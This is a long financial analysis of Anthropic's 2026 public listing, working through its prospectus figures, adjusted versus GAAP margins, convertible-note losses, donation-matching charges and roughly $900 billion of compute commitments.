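The message was sent privately, which also fits the stage the listing had reached. Dong reported that Anthropic had planned to publish its prospectus the week before, then decided to show documents to a small group of investors first and take their questions. Investors about to judge a $2 trillion valuation would naturally ask whether the second quarter's profit had been a one-off. On September 6, AllMind found that traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, put the chance of a listing by October 31 at 88.5%. The shares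 began trading in November.

Anthropic's results looked good next to OpenAI's. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. The operating loss was $20.92 billion, and the net loss was $60.4 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft. OpenAI had not filed these accounts publicly, but Ed Zitron reported them and the Financial Times verified his reporting.

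OpenAI thus spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and Anthropic spent about $2.84 in the first half of that year. The two companies' finances looked similar in 2025, but Anthropic stood out in September 2026 because its costs had since fallen so far relative to sales. Comparing Anthropic's 2026 quarters with OpenAI's 2025 losses overstates the difference if OpenAI has also improved since then.

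OpenAI had also submitted a confidential draft in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune on September 12 that the company would stay private through 2026. Dong reported that Altman thought a listing that year would be unwise because the dispute over AI safety was unresolved. Even without OpenAI, Anthropic would not be the only leading AI developer on the stock market. Primack (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that Alphabet, which owns Google, and SpaceX were already trading.

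### Amodei's call to slow down

On the same Saturday, the day before the FT story, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the AI industry had to slow down improvements in its models' capabilities. Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him. A few days earlier, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Dong described how staff at rival laboratories had talked privately for weeks because of recent security incidents, unease about what the newest models could do and a belief that the Trump administration was unlikely to step in.

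Within two days, investors heard that Anthropic expected another adjusted profit and that its chief executive wanted the industry to hold back the work on which its future sales depended. Some people on social media suggested that the company might delay its listing because of new questions about regulation and product liability. Primack, citing several sources, thought it would go ahead because Anthropic still needed the money and could sell much more use of the models it had already released. He added that the company could even present the safety debate as a reason to list, by arguing that public companies have to be more open.

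Primack also mentioned a cynical reading, in which "pacing" would improve Anthropic's results by cutting its spending on compute. Dong similarly said that a slower pace could save billions of dollars in training costs but might let competitors catch up. Adjusted operating income counts training as a cost, so less training would raise it, at least until customers left for better models, but would not change the 80% gross margin.

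The theory doesn't explain the September message, because a proposal published on September 12 could hardly have affected a quarter that ended on September 30. The later savings are also doubtful, because by October Anthropic had committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute and would owe most of it even if the chips stood idle. A slowdown would help Anthropic's finances mainly if the company could order less new capacity or use the spare chips to serve more customers.

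Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October prospectus, concluded that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. This condition reduces the risk that competitors would catch up, but it makes any saving depend on companies that Anthropic does not control. In a November CNBC interview quoted by Huamani, Amodei compared the policy to driving at 90 miles an hour in a car that could do 200. He said Anthropic would spend the surplus on "building the model in the right way", which suggests that he did not have lower costs in mind.

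## The October prospectus and the $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic made its S-1 public on Monday, October 26, and outsiders could read its full accounts for the first time. The accounts ran only to June 30, just before the quarter that the September message was about. Some people accused the company of hiding its third-quarter results. Mowshowitz thought this unrealistic, because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier and figures in a prospectus have to meet a high standard. He expected Anthropic to add the results by amendment, and it did a week later.

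Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, noted that the total of Anthropic's compute commitments was also missing. The text read "more than $" followed by an empty space.

The filing did define "adjusted". AllMind had noted in September that the S-1 would be the first place the public could find a definition.

### The first half of 2026

Most of the figures below come from Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue and compute to the nearest million. "Other operating costs" is the amount left over after the named costs.

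| Six months to June 30, 2026 | $ billion | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 | 100% |
| Compute and infrastructure | −8.95 | 55% |
| Staff | −3.15 | 19% |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | −3.17 | 19% |
| Other operating costs | about −1.7 | 11% |
| *Operating loss under GAAP* | *−0.69* | *−4%* |
| *Adjusted operating income* | *1.62* | *10%* |
| *Net loss* | *−80.75* | *−496%* |

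Sales, marketing and partnerships cost slightly more than staff did, partly because that expense includes the cloud providers' cut. If the cut was 6 to 10% of revenue, as Axios's source estimated, it made up between a third and a half of the expense.

Most coverage compared the operating loss of $693 million with the loss of $2.14 billion a year earlier. The improvement looks much larger when compared with the six months in between. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*, gave an operating loss of $8.06 billion for all of 2025, which leaves $5.92 billion for the second half. Anthropic therefore cut its operating loss by almost 90% from one half-year to the next, while its revenue rose from $3.4 billion to $16.3 billion.

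### What the adjusted figure leaves out

The filing's definition, as Nolan reported it, leaves out stock-based compensation and non-cash charitable contributions, which for the half-year came to:

$1.62 billion + $0.69 billion = $2.31 billion

Training compute is not among the exclusions, and the size of the compute expense supports earlier reports that training is counted as a cost. The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. The filed compute expense for that year was about $7.3 billion. That total combines Sacra's figure for the first nine months with a fourth-quarter figure calculated from Tully's report that revenue was 0.69 times compute costs. If the expense had covered only serving customers, it would have been well under half that size.

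Anthropic's adjusted margins imply that it excluded about $1.1 billion of costs in the first quarter and $1.2 billion in the second. Bloomberg described these costs in September as exceptional or one-time, but such costs do not usually recur a quarter later at nearly the same size.

Even the charitable contributions may recur. Sacra describes about $2 billion of those made in the third quarter as donation matching, which presumably continues for as long as the donors keep giving. Weinberg wrote that nonprofits were about to receive enormous sums, at a cost to shareholders.

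Stock pay uses no cash, so the $1.62 billion figure, which excludes it, is closer to what Anthropic's operations could contribute toward the next quarter's bills than the $693 million loss is. Operating cash flow was higher still, at $3.93 billion, although Anthropic attributed the improvement partly to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers.

But stock pay recurs every quarter, and *Today's signal*, a newsletter from Analytics Drift, warned in May against calling the first forecast profit a turning point without accounting for stock pay. If the whole $2.31 billion in the half-year accounts was stock and Anthropic recorded it under staff costs, stock made up almost three-quarters of those costs. The proportion is lower if some of the money went to charity, but even half would be a large part of the pay bill to exclude.

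At May's valuation of $965 billion, the $2.31 billion share-award expense equals only about 0.24% of Anthropic, or roughly half a percent a year. That may understate the dilution of existing shareholders, because GAAP generally fixes the cost of a share award at its value on the day the company grants it. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, so shares granted then were worth perhaps four or five times as much by the following May, but the expense is still based on their original value.

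A defender of the adjusted measure can reply that investors already allow for past grants if they count all the shares promised to staff when calculating earnings per share, so deducting the expense as well would count those shares twice. This is a good answer for past grants, but it does not cover the shares Anthropic will have to grant in future to keep its researchers. The GAAP figure therefore seems the better starting point for estimating what a share is worth, and the adjusted figure is more useful for judging whether the company can pay its bills.

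### How a higher valuation produced a loss

Nearly all of the $80.75 billion net loss came from convertible notes and similar instruments, and most of it arose because Anthropic had become more valuable. The operating loss was less than 1% of the net loss, and the dispute over stock pay concerns at most $2.31 billion.

A company normally keeps an ordinary loan in its accounts at about the amount it borrowed. But if the debt turns into shares, GAAP allows, and sometimes requires, the company to restate it each quarter at its fair value, an estimate of what a buyer would pay for it at that date.

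Suppose a start-up worth $10 billion borrows $100 million, and the lender can exchange the note for 1% of the company. Then new investors value the company at $20 billion. The 1% is now worth $200 million, so the note is worth at least that much, and the start-up has to raise the debt in its accounts to $200 million. It has gained no asset to offset the increase, so its equity, which is its assets minus its debts, falls by $100 million. The start-up reports that fall as a loss on its income statement.

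| $ million | Note issued | Valuation doubles | Note converts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Debt on the note | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Value recorded for new shares | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Accumulated loss | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| *Equity* | *0* | *−100* | *100* |

The start-up's cash doesn't change after it receives the loan, but the loss measures a cost to the other shareholders. If the company had waited and sold shares at the $20 billion valuation, it would have given up 0.5% of itself for the same $100 million. The extra half percent it gives up under the loan is worth $100 million.

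They are still better off, though, since their 99% went from $9.9 billion to $19.8 billion. The company's accounts do not show this gain, because under GAAP a company cannot record a profit when investors raise its valuation. Good news for shareholders can therefore appear in the accounts as a large loss. If the valuation fell back to $10 billion before the note converted, the start-up would report a gain of $100 million, even though the quarter had probably been terrible.

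Anthropic recorded $72.4 billion of such changes in the first half of 2026. Its valuation, not counting the new money, rose by $520 billion, from $380 billion in February to $900 billion in May. Instruments that convert into about 14% of the company would have gained roughly $72.4 billion from that rise. The 14% figure is only a rough guide to how much of Anthropic the holders could claim, because some of the gain may date from before the February round and Sacra lists derivative liabilities alongside the notes. The size of these liabilities depends on the price of something else, such as the company's shares, but need not rise in step with it.

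Franzen found a further $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments in the cash-flow statement. With these charges, the net loss can be roughly reconstructed:

$0.69 billion + $72.4 billion + $8.72 billion ≈ $81.8 billion

The sum is about $1.1 billion more than the reported loss, so Anthropic must have had about that much other income, presumably mostly interest on the money it had raised.

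Private notes have no daily market price, so Anthropic has to estimate their value. Before the filing, capefearadvisors called valuing such instruments one of the hardest judgments in an AI company's accounts. It also noted that auditors do not have to identify the items they found hardest to check until a newly listed company's first annual report. An error in these estimates could change the net loss by billions of dollars but would not affect revenue, the operating loss or cash.

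OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was about $40 billion larger than its operating loss, and capefearadvisors attributed the difference to the same kind of revaluation.

### Amazon's gain from the same rise

Investors in Anthropic recorded gains as its share price rose. According to AllMind, Amazon's quarterly report showed that the company's Anthropic preferred stock gained about $50.5 billion in value in the second quarter. Preferred stock usually has some priority over ordinary shares, and Amazon's carries no votes. Amazon attributed the increase to the prices in Anthropic's funding rounds. It had already recorded a $12.3 billion increase in the first quarter, mostly from the same stock. Amazon had invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes from 2023 to 2025.

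These gains made Amazon's profit hard to interpret. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Booked a $53.4 Billion Gain, Mostly From Anthropic* put its non-operating income for the second quarter at $53.4 billion before tax. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *亚马逊第二季度净利润增长245% 投资Anthropic等大赚534亿美元* (2026) reported that Amazon's net income rose 245% from a year earlier, to $62.6 billion, while its operating income rose 43%, to $27.5 billion. The revaluation brought Amazon no cash. Its free cash flow for the twelve months to June was negative $7.6 billion, mainly because it spent much more on property and equipment.

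capefearadvisors summed up the relationship by saying that the investor's gain is the issuer's charge. This is a useful rule for notes, but Amazon's $50.5 billion gain was on preferred stock. A company that counts its preferred stock as equity does not normally record a loss when the price rises. Amazon's gain is therefore probably not the other side of any particular part of Anthropic's $72.4 billion charge, even though the May funding round was a major cause of both. Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake.

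### What happens when the notes convert

When a note converts, the company removes the debt and records new shares in its place, as the last column of the example shows. The charges then stop because no debt is left to revalue, and equity rises by the full value of the debt removed.

The earlier losses stay in the accounts as part of the accumulated deficit, the running total of the company's losses since it began, so Anthropic could make good profits for years and still report a large accumulated deficit. Other shareholders also still bear the cost, because the former noteholders now own part of the company and its future earnings.

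Mowshowitz dismissed the $80 billion loss, arguing that the notes were "already de facto converted". This makes economic sense, because a holder has little reason to ask for repayment once the shares behind a note are worth several times the loan. But the accounts still treated at least some of these instruments as liabilities after June, and Sacra reports another $21.9 billion of fair-value charges in the third quarter. Net income would remain a poor guide to the business until the instruments formally converted, and the conversion could bring one last revaluation.

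### Two readings of the same accounts

News of the net loss came out before the filing did. On October 21, BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026) carried a Reuters story based on a draft prospectus. The story led with the loss but attributed much of it to the rising value of bonds that convert into shares. Quasim's *Anthropic posts $80.7 billion loss in first half of 2026* (2026), published the same day, linked the loss in the headline to surging infrastructure costs.

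Infrastructure costs were too small to produce a loss of that size. Anthropic's total compute bill was about a ninth of the net loss, and its revenue was almost twice that bill. Operating costs were about $1.04 for every dollar of revenue, not the roughly $6 that the headline loss would suggest if taken literally.

The loss also led much of the coverage on October 26. Katz (2026) put it before revenue in the headline, *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*. Nolan called it one of the largest half-year losses any company had recorded, then explained that most of it came from the notes.

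Others gave more weight to measures other than the net loss. Tully called most of the loss a "paper deficit" and the underlying performance surprisingly excellent, citing the 10% adjusted margin. EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026) reported a similar view from a PitchBook analyst, who pointed to the much smaller operating loss and the positive operating cash flow. Mowshowitz went furthest, citing the half-year's cash flow as evidence that Anthropic was profitable.

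These writers were right to set aside the $80.7 billion net loss when judging the business, because most of it reflected a higher price for Anthropic's shares. But "profitable" is too strong a word for the half-year. Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit under GAAP was smaller than its first-quarter loss, so the half-year was profitable only when stock pay and charitable gifts are excluded. Positive cash flow doesn't change that, and it partly reflected the timing of payments.

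Anthropic was more cautious than its admirers. Nolan quoted the filing's warning that the company's costs would increase and "our losses will continue". Companies write such warnings partly to protect against lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence about any particular quarter. Still, it is hard to reconcile with reading the accounts as proof that Anthropic was already reliably profitable.

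## How the third quarter came out

On October 14, two weeks after the quarter ended, Anthropic told prospective investors in San Francisco that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion and that it had made an adjusted profit. Amodei and the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, met the investors. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, attributed the revenue figure to the Financial Times, two attendees who spoke to Reuters, and people who spoke to Bloomberg.

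The press did not learn how large the adjusted profit was or which costs it left out. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the Financial Times' source also did not say whether the revenue was gross or net. Wheatley called the profit Anthropic's first, but International Business Times' *Anthropic's Quarterly Revenue Jumps. The Company Says It's Now Cash-Flow Positive* (2026) correctly counted it as the second in a row.

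Unofficial figures warranted caution that month. Wheatley reported that a week earlier the Financial Times had cut its estimate of OpenAI's annualized revenue from about $68 billion to $50 billion because of a miscalculation, and technology stocks fell. Anthropic's revenue figure proved much more accurate. On November 2, the company reported $16.956 billion in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), about 1% more than it had told investors.

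### Two figures for the adjusted margin

The profit figures matched less closely. Anthropic told the October meeting that its adjusted operating margin was 11%, according to Hürriyet Daily News, but the margin in the filing less than three weeks later was 15%, a difference of roughly $0.6 billion in profit.

None of the coverage explains this difference. The final revenue was only $156 million higher, which would have raised the margin by less than one percentage point even if all of it had been profit. The figures also do not fit the possibility that Anthropic excluded fewer costs in October, since adding back only charitable contributions gives a margin of about 8%, and adding back only stock-based compensation gives about 3%.

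The second-quarter figures show a similar gap. 凤凰网's *Anthropic三季度营收168亿美元，撑得起2万亿美元IPO吗？* (2026) cited a September report by The Information that put the adjusted margin at −13% in the first quarter and a positive single-digit figure in the second. The filing has the same first-quarter figure but gives 19% for the second. A change in the definition of adjusted margin would probably have altered the first-quarter figure too, so it is an unlikely explanation. The Information's second-quarter figure may have come from the May forecast, which implied a margin of about 5%, but that would not explain the third-quarter gap.

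Whether the margin rose or fell depends on which figures are used. It rose from single digits to 11% in the September and October figures, and 凤凰网 described it as still improving, but it fell from 19% to 15% in the filing. The filing deserves more weight because it sets out the costs behind the margin and Anthropic is legally responsible for its accuracy, although Rijo noted that the interim accounts were unaudited.

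### From an operating loss to an adjusted profit

Under GAAP, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after operating income of $974 million in the second. The table shows the adjustments to each result. Revenue and the operating result come from the filing, as Rijo reported them, and operating expenses are the difference between the two. The third-quarter costs added back come from EconoTimes, and the second-quarter amounts marked "about" are calculated from the 19% margin.

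| $ billion | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.555 | 16.956 |
| Operating expenses | −10.581 | −17.523 |
| *Operating income or loss under GAAP* | *0.974* | *−0.567* |
| Stock-based compensation and non-cash charitable contributions added back | about 1.2 | 3.03 |
| *Adjusted operating income* | *about 2.2* | *2.46* |
| Operating margin under GAAP | 8% | −3% |
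| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted figures agree with *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026), which reported that adjusted operating income rose by $300 million to $2.5 billion.

Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion in the third quarter after all running costs, including training, but before stock-based compensation and non-cash charitable contributions. Under GAAP, it had an operating loss, and its net loss was $23.3 billion, which Nolan attributed mostly to the rising value of its convertible notes.

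The September claim was therefore correct, but the forecast was slightly less safe than July's sales had made it look. Adjusted costs rose by 55% from the second quarter, fairly close to the rise of almost 75% that would have eliminated the profit at July's level of sales.

Of the $3.03 billion that Anthropic added back, $1.07 billion was stock-based compensation and $1.96 billion was charitable contributions. Adding back only the contributions is enough to make the quarter positive:

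−$0.567 billion + $1.96 billion ≈ $1.4 billion

One objection to adjusted profit is that it ignores stock pay. With all of the quarter's stock pay counted as a cost, Anthropic would still have made about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. But whether the third quarter was profitable on that basis depends on how one treats the charitable contributions.

Coverage of the filing mostly led with the losses. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) put the operating loss in its headline, and an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), called profit "still elusive". MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported that the second quarter was the only profitable one of the past seven. That is correct for GAAP operating income, so the third quarter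 was not a second straight profitable quarter under GAAP. The second and third quarters combined still had GAAP operating income of $407 million.

### The donation-matching charge

Nearly all of the $1.96 billion in charitable contributions came from a program in which Anthropic matches its employees' donations. According to the filing, as Rijo quoted it, the program's non-cash charges were $2.0 billion and were one of the two main reasons for the operating loss.

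The charge used no cash, so Anthropic presumably makes its matching gifts in shares. If an employee gave shares worth $1 million to a charity and the company matched the gift one for one (the ratio is invented), the company would give the charity another $1 million of shares and record an expense of $1 million. The company's bank balance would not change, but the other shareholders would own a slightly smaller part of the company.

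The cost of such a program depends on how much employees give and what the shares are worth. The third-quarter charge was almost twice the quarter's stock-based compensation for the whole staff. It averages roughly $370,000 for each of about 5,300 employees, so a fairly small number of people with very valuable shares probably account for most of it.

More of these charges are likely. A listing makes it easier for employees to sell or give away shares, and if the share price rises, a promise to match a given number of shares becomes more expensive. The sums that Weinberg described as on their way to nonprofits were so large that most of the giving was probably still to come.

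A charge of $2 billion every quarter is much less certain. Anthropic's stock pay and charitable contributions together were $2.31 billion in the first half of 2026, so the third-quarter charge was unusually large. Employees may have given a lot at once in the months before the listing, and Anthropic may limit how much it will match. It seems best to treat donation matching as an irregular cost that will return in some quarters. An investor who always leaves it out of forecasts will probably overstate what shareholders receive.

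### Stock pay still to come

Stock-based compensation is likely to grow. EconoTimes reported that, as of September 30, Anthropic had not yet recorded $32.3 billion of restricted stock units as an expense. These units are shares promised to employees, usually on the condition that they stay for a set time.

At the third quarter's rate of $1.07 billion, recording this expense would take more than seven years. Companies commonly spread such awards over about four years. On that schedule, the existing awards alone would cost about $2 billion a quarter.

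The cost could also vary between quarters. Some private companies grant units that employees receive only after a listing, and they record much of the accumulated expense in the quarter they list. If Anthropic's units have this condition, its fourth-quarter GAAP result will be much worse than its adjusted one. Even if they don't, the two measures will probably still differ widely in quarters with little donation matching.

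### $5 billion of compute at short notice

Anthropic's other stated reason for the operating loss was $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. Deutscher said Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter it needed more than it had expected and had to buy the rest at a premium. According to the filing, short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts.

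The higher price is to be expected. A customer that signs for several years gives the supplier an assured income, so the supplier can commit to building a data center and buying chips. A customer that needs capacity within weeks has to compete for what is available with other AI companies that are also short of it, and the supplier has to find a new customer when the contract ends.

The $5.0 billion is the full cost of computing capacity that Anthropic used to run its business, which makes it quite different from the $2 billion charge for donation matching, though Deutscher called both charges in the same passage. Anthropic would have had to pay for that capacity at some price and could have avoided only the premium. The whole amount therefore remains a cost in adjusted operating income, and removing it to estimate a "normal" profit would be a mistake.

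Anthropic did not say how large the premium was, but a modest one would have been enough to cause the operating loss. If short-term compute cost 13% more than multi-year capacity, the same computing would have cost about $4.43 billion on a long contract, and the $0.57 billion saved would have brought the GAAP result to zero. A premium of about 18% would explain the whole fall in the adjusted margin from 19% to 15%, if the second quarter had no similar premium. The phrase "significantly more" could easily mean a difference of that size.

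Total compute expense also rose quickly. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic told the October investors that each dollar of compute cost had produced about $1.70 of revenue. At that ratio, the final revenue implies a compute expense of about $10 billion, half of it from the short-term contracts. In the table, "other running costs" means adjusted costs minus compute.

| $ billion | Second quarter | Third quarter | Increase |
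|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | about 5.6 | about 10.0 | 4.4 |
| Other running costs | about 3.8 | about 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Stock pay and charitable contributions | about 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| *All operating expenses* | *10.6* | *17.5* | *6.9* |

Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third. Additional compute took about 82 cents of each extra dollar, up from about 32 cents in the second quarter. Other running costs grew much more slowly than revenue, so the whole decline in the adjusted margin came from compute.

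Anthropic still made an adjusted profit after the SpaceX discount ended, but it spent about 59 cents on compute per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. This was a step backward by Rolfes's test of whether compute would keep taking a smaller share of revenue. The longer trend is still favorable. A year earlier, Anthropic had spent about $1.50 on compute for every dollar of revenue. MarketWatch reported that compute and infrastructure spending had since risen 382%, while revenue had risen 1,127%.

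Paying a premium could still have been sensible. If serving a customer costs less than 20 cents per dollar of revenue, as the September gross margin implied, Anthropic can pay much more than usual for that capacity and still make money on the sale.

But serving customers cannot account for all of the extra compute. At a gross margin of 80%, serving them would have cost at most $3.4 billion in the third quarter, less than the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term capacity. Some of that capacity must have gone to training or other work, or freed long-term capacity for that work. The return on that part of the spending depends on how well future models sell.

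Anthropic expects the premium to shrink. Nolan reported that the company plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity from Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure, as that capacity becomes available. This would help the margin only if Anthropic forecasts its needs better than it did in 2026, or grows more slowly. It will have to buy at short notice again if demand exceeds what it booked a year or more earlier, and it will have long contracts for capacity it does not need if demand falls short. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, wrote in a note quoted by MarketWatch that Anthropic had used capital efficiently so far, but that moving toward direct control of its computing would test this.

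### Slower growth

Third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than second-quarter revenue, which had grown by 144%. Growth slowed partly because a larger company has to add more sales to grow by the same percentage. Another 144% increase would have required revenue of $28 billion. But growth also slowed in dollars, with Anthropic adding $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

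Much of the third-quarter increase came from growth before the quarter began. Sacra gives run-rate revenue of $65 billion in July and $80 billion in October. If July's figure was that month's revenue multiplied by twelve, Anthropic's revenue was about $5.4 billion in July and averaged about $5.8 billion a month in August and September. Sales would then have grown only slightly during the quarter before rising faster in October, to about $6.7 billion. Growth may have been steadier than that, because a run rate measured at the end of July would be higher than the month's actual revenue.

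Lower prices explain very little of the slowdown in revenue growth. The filing, as Nolan quoted it, estimated that contractual discounts and price cuts on new model versions reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47% if customers had used Claude just as much. They would probably have used it somewhat less at higher prices, so the net effect was probably smaller.

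Nolan thought the price cuts might be a response to competitors' cuts. Deutscher also pointed to competition from open models, OpenAI and Google, and noted that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon outperformed Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks. Gemini 4 Carbon came out in late October, too late to affect third-quarter sales. Cheaper rivals may have taken some business earlier, but the filing's $600 million includes only the effect of lower prices, not the loss of customers who left or sent part of their work elsewhere.

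A shortage of computing capacity is another possible explanation. Anthropic was paying a premium for compute because it needed more than it had expected, and a company with weak demand would have had less reason to do so. The higher run rate in October also fits, since sales could have grown as new capacity became available. But a supplier that cannot meet demand does not usually need to cut prices. A shortage and lower prices could still have occurred together if newer models were cheaper to run, or if large customers had negotiated their discounts earlier. The short-term compute purchases are also imperfect evidence of customer demand, because Anthropic needs the same chips for training.

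The capacity explanation seems somewhat better supported than a loss of customers, but the available accounts cannot settle the matter because they do not show how many requests Anthropic turned away or how much business it lost to rivals. A few days before the amended filing, Williams (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the reason for the slower growth was the biggest open question about the company's finances. Williams thought Anthropic would easily be able to pay for the compute it had ordered if revenue continued to grow exponentially over the coming year.

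## Cash in hand and $895 billion of compute commitments

The investors Anthropic tried to reassure in September were worried about cash, which adjusted profit does not measure. The first-half accounts showed operating cash flow of $3.93 billion, compared with −$1.5 billion a year earlier. Tully was surprised to find that Anthropic had spent only $482 million on property and equipment. Subtracting that from operating cash flow leaves about $3.45 billion of free cash flow. Anthropic was therefore generating cash well ahead of its own projections, in which cash flow turned positive no earlier than 2027.

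Adjusted profit of $1.62 billion made up less than half of the operating cash flow. Part of the other $2.3 billion came from the timing of payments, which can reverse in a later quarter, and part was probably interest earned on money raised from investors.

Nolan reported that Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity on September 30. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counted $14.8 billion of that as an unused credit line, which would become debt if Anthropic drew on it. Anthropic itself held $131.9 billion, with $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. That was about $10 billion more than the $122 billion Tully found in the October filing. Adjusted operating income in the third quarter was only about $2.5 billion, so most of the increase must have come from elsewhere, such as new investment, borrowing or the timing of payments.

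In November Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its share sale and $26.0 billion from a private placement, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Those proceeds and the September balance total about $250 billion. Free cash flow in the first half was less than 2% of that amount, so nearly all of it came from investors and lenders.

### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

The amended filing of November 2 put Anthropic's purchase commitments and signed leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Neither total includes the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic estimated it would spend on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, from 2028 to 2031.

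Most of these contracts are very new. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) lists $54.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases not yet started at the end of 2025. By June 30, the purchase commitments had grown to $265.6 billion and the leases to $321.4 billion, and Anthropic added about $245 billion of minimum obligations after that. The categories partly overlap, so the total is rough, but commitments seem to have grown more than eightfold in ten months.

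The table lists the largest contracts with a published amount. The cloud minimums and their yearly averages come from Sean. The other two amounts come from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and their averages are calculated as if spending were even.

| Contract | Total, $ billion | Period | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google cloud | at least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 16.5 |
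| Amazon | at least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 11.0 |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | 6.7 |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | May 2026 to 2029 | about 33 |
| Equipment lease | 125.2, before interest | five years | 25.0 |

If Anthropic uses all the SpaceX capacity, it will pay SpaceX about as much per year as it will pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google was $114.5 billion in the October filing, so by Rijo's figures it rose by almost $7 billion in a week.

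These five contracts come to about $522 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in October, of which about $85 billion was with suppliers outside the table, such as Nscale and Lambda. Together, the five contracts and that $85 billion leave roughly $290 billion of the $895.4 billion total. Most of the remainder is presumably for buildings, power and more chips for Anthropic's own dedicated capacity, since Nolan reported that much of the total relates to that plan.

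News reports in late October gave very different totals because Anthropic had left its total blank. Kahn's upper figure of $750 billion matches the sum of the $475 billion of cloud purchases, the equipment lease and the top of the TPU estimate. Forlini added the TPU estimate to $417 billion of other deals and dated those deals to December 31, 2025. That date is hard to believe, because Anthropic's commitments and leases that had not yet started came to only about $105 billion at the end of 2025.

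### When the payments fall due

According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion of the commitments in the filing falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. The last column below compares the yearly average with four times third-quarter revenue ($67.8 billion).

| Period | Total, $ billion | Average per year, $ billion | Share of annualized third-quarter revenue |
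|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 | 104% |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 | 173% |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 | 44% |

At the end of September, Anthropic had almost twice the money it needed for the first year's payments, not counting any income from customers. That gives investors somewhat less reason to worry about 2027, but the heaviest known payments come in the three years after that.

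The lower average after 2030 will probably not bring much relief. Five-year chip leases will have ended by then or soon after, and Anthropic will have to sign new ones to keep serving the same customers.

### Which contracts Anthropic could leave

Anthropic could not cancel 70%, or about $441 billion, of the $630 billion in seven contracts that Tully added up. Google and Amazon have the stronger protection. If Anthropic buys less than the minimum, it must pay the difference, an arrangement called a true-up. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Microsoft's contract has a similar exception for breach, and Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

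Delivery matters for the other contracts too because, as Sean noted, Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they hand over capacity. In late October Microsoft told investors that some of the capacity it rents from others was running late. A delay would postpone Anthropic's payments but could also push the company back to short-term compute, whose higher price helped cause the third-quarter operating loss.

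### Anthropic Direct

In an ordinary cloud contract, a company such as Amazon owns the building and the chips and charges Anthropic to use them. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan for dedicated capacity, partners such as Fluidstack find the land and power and run the data center, while Anthropic leases the chips itself and is the site's only user. The first of these data centers opened in 2026.

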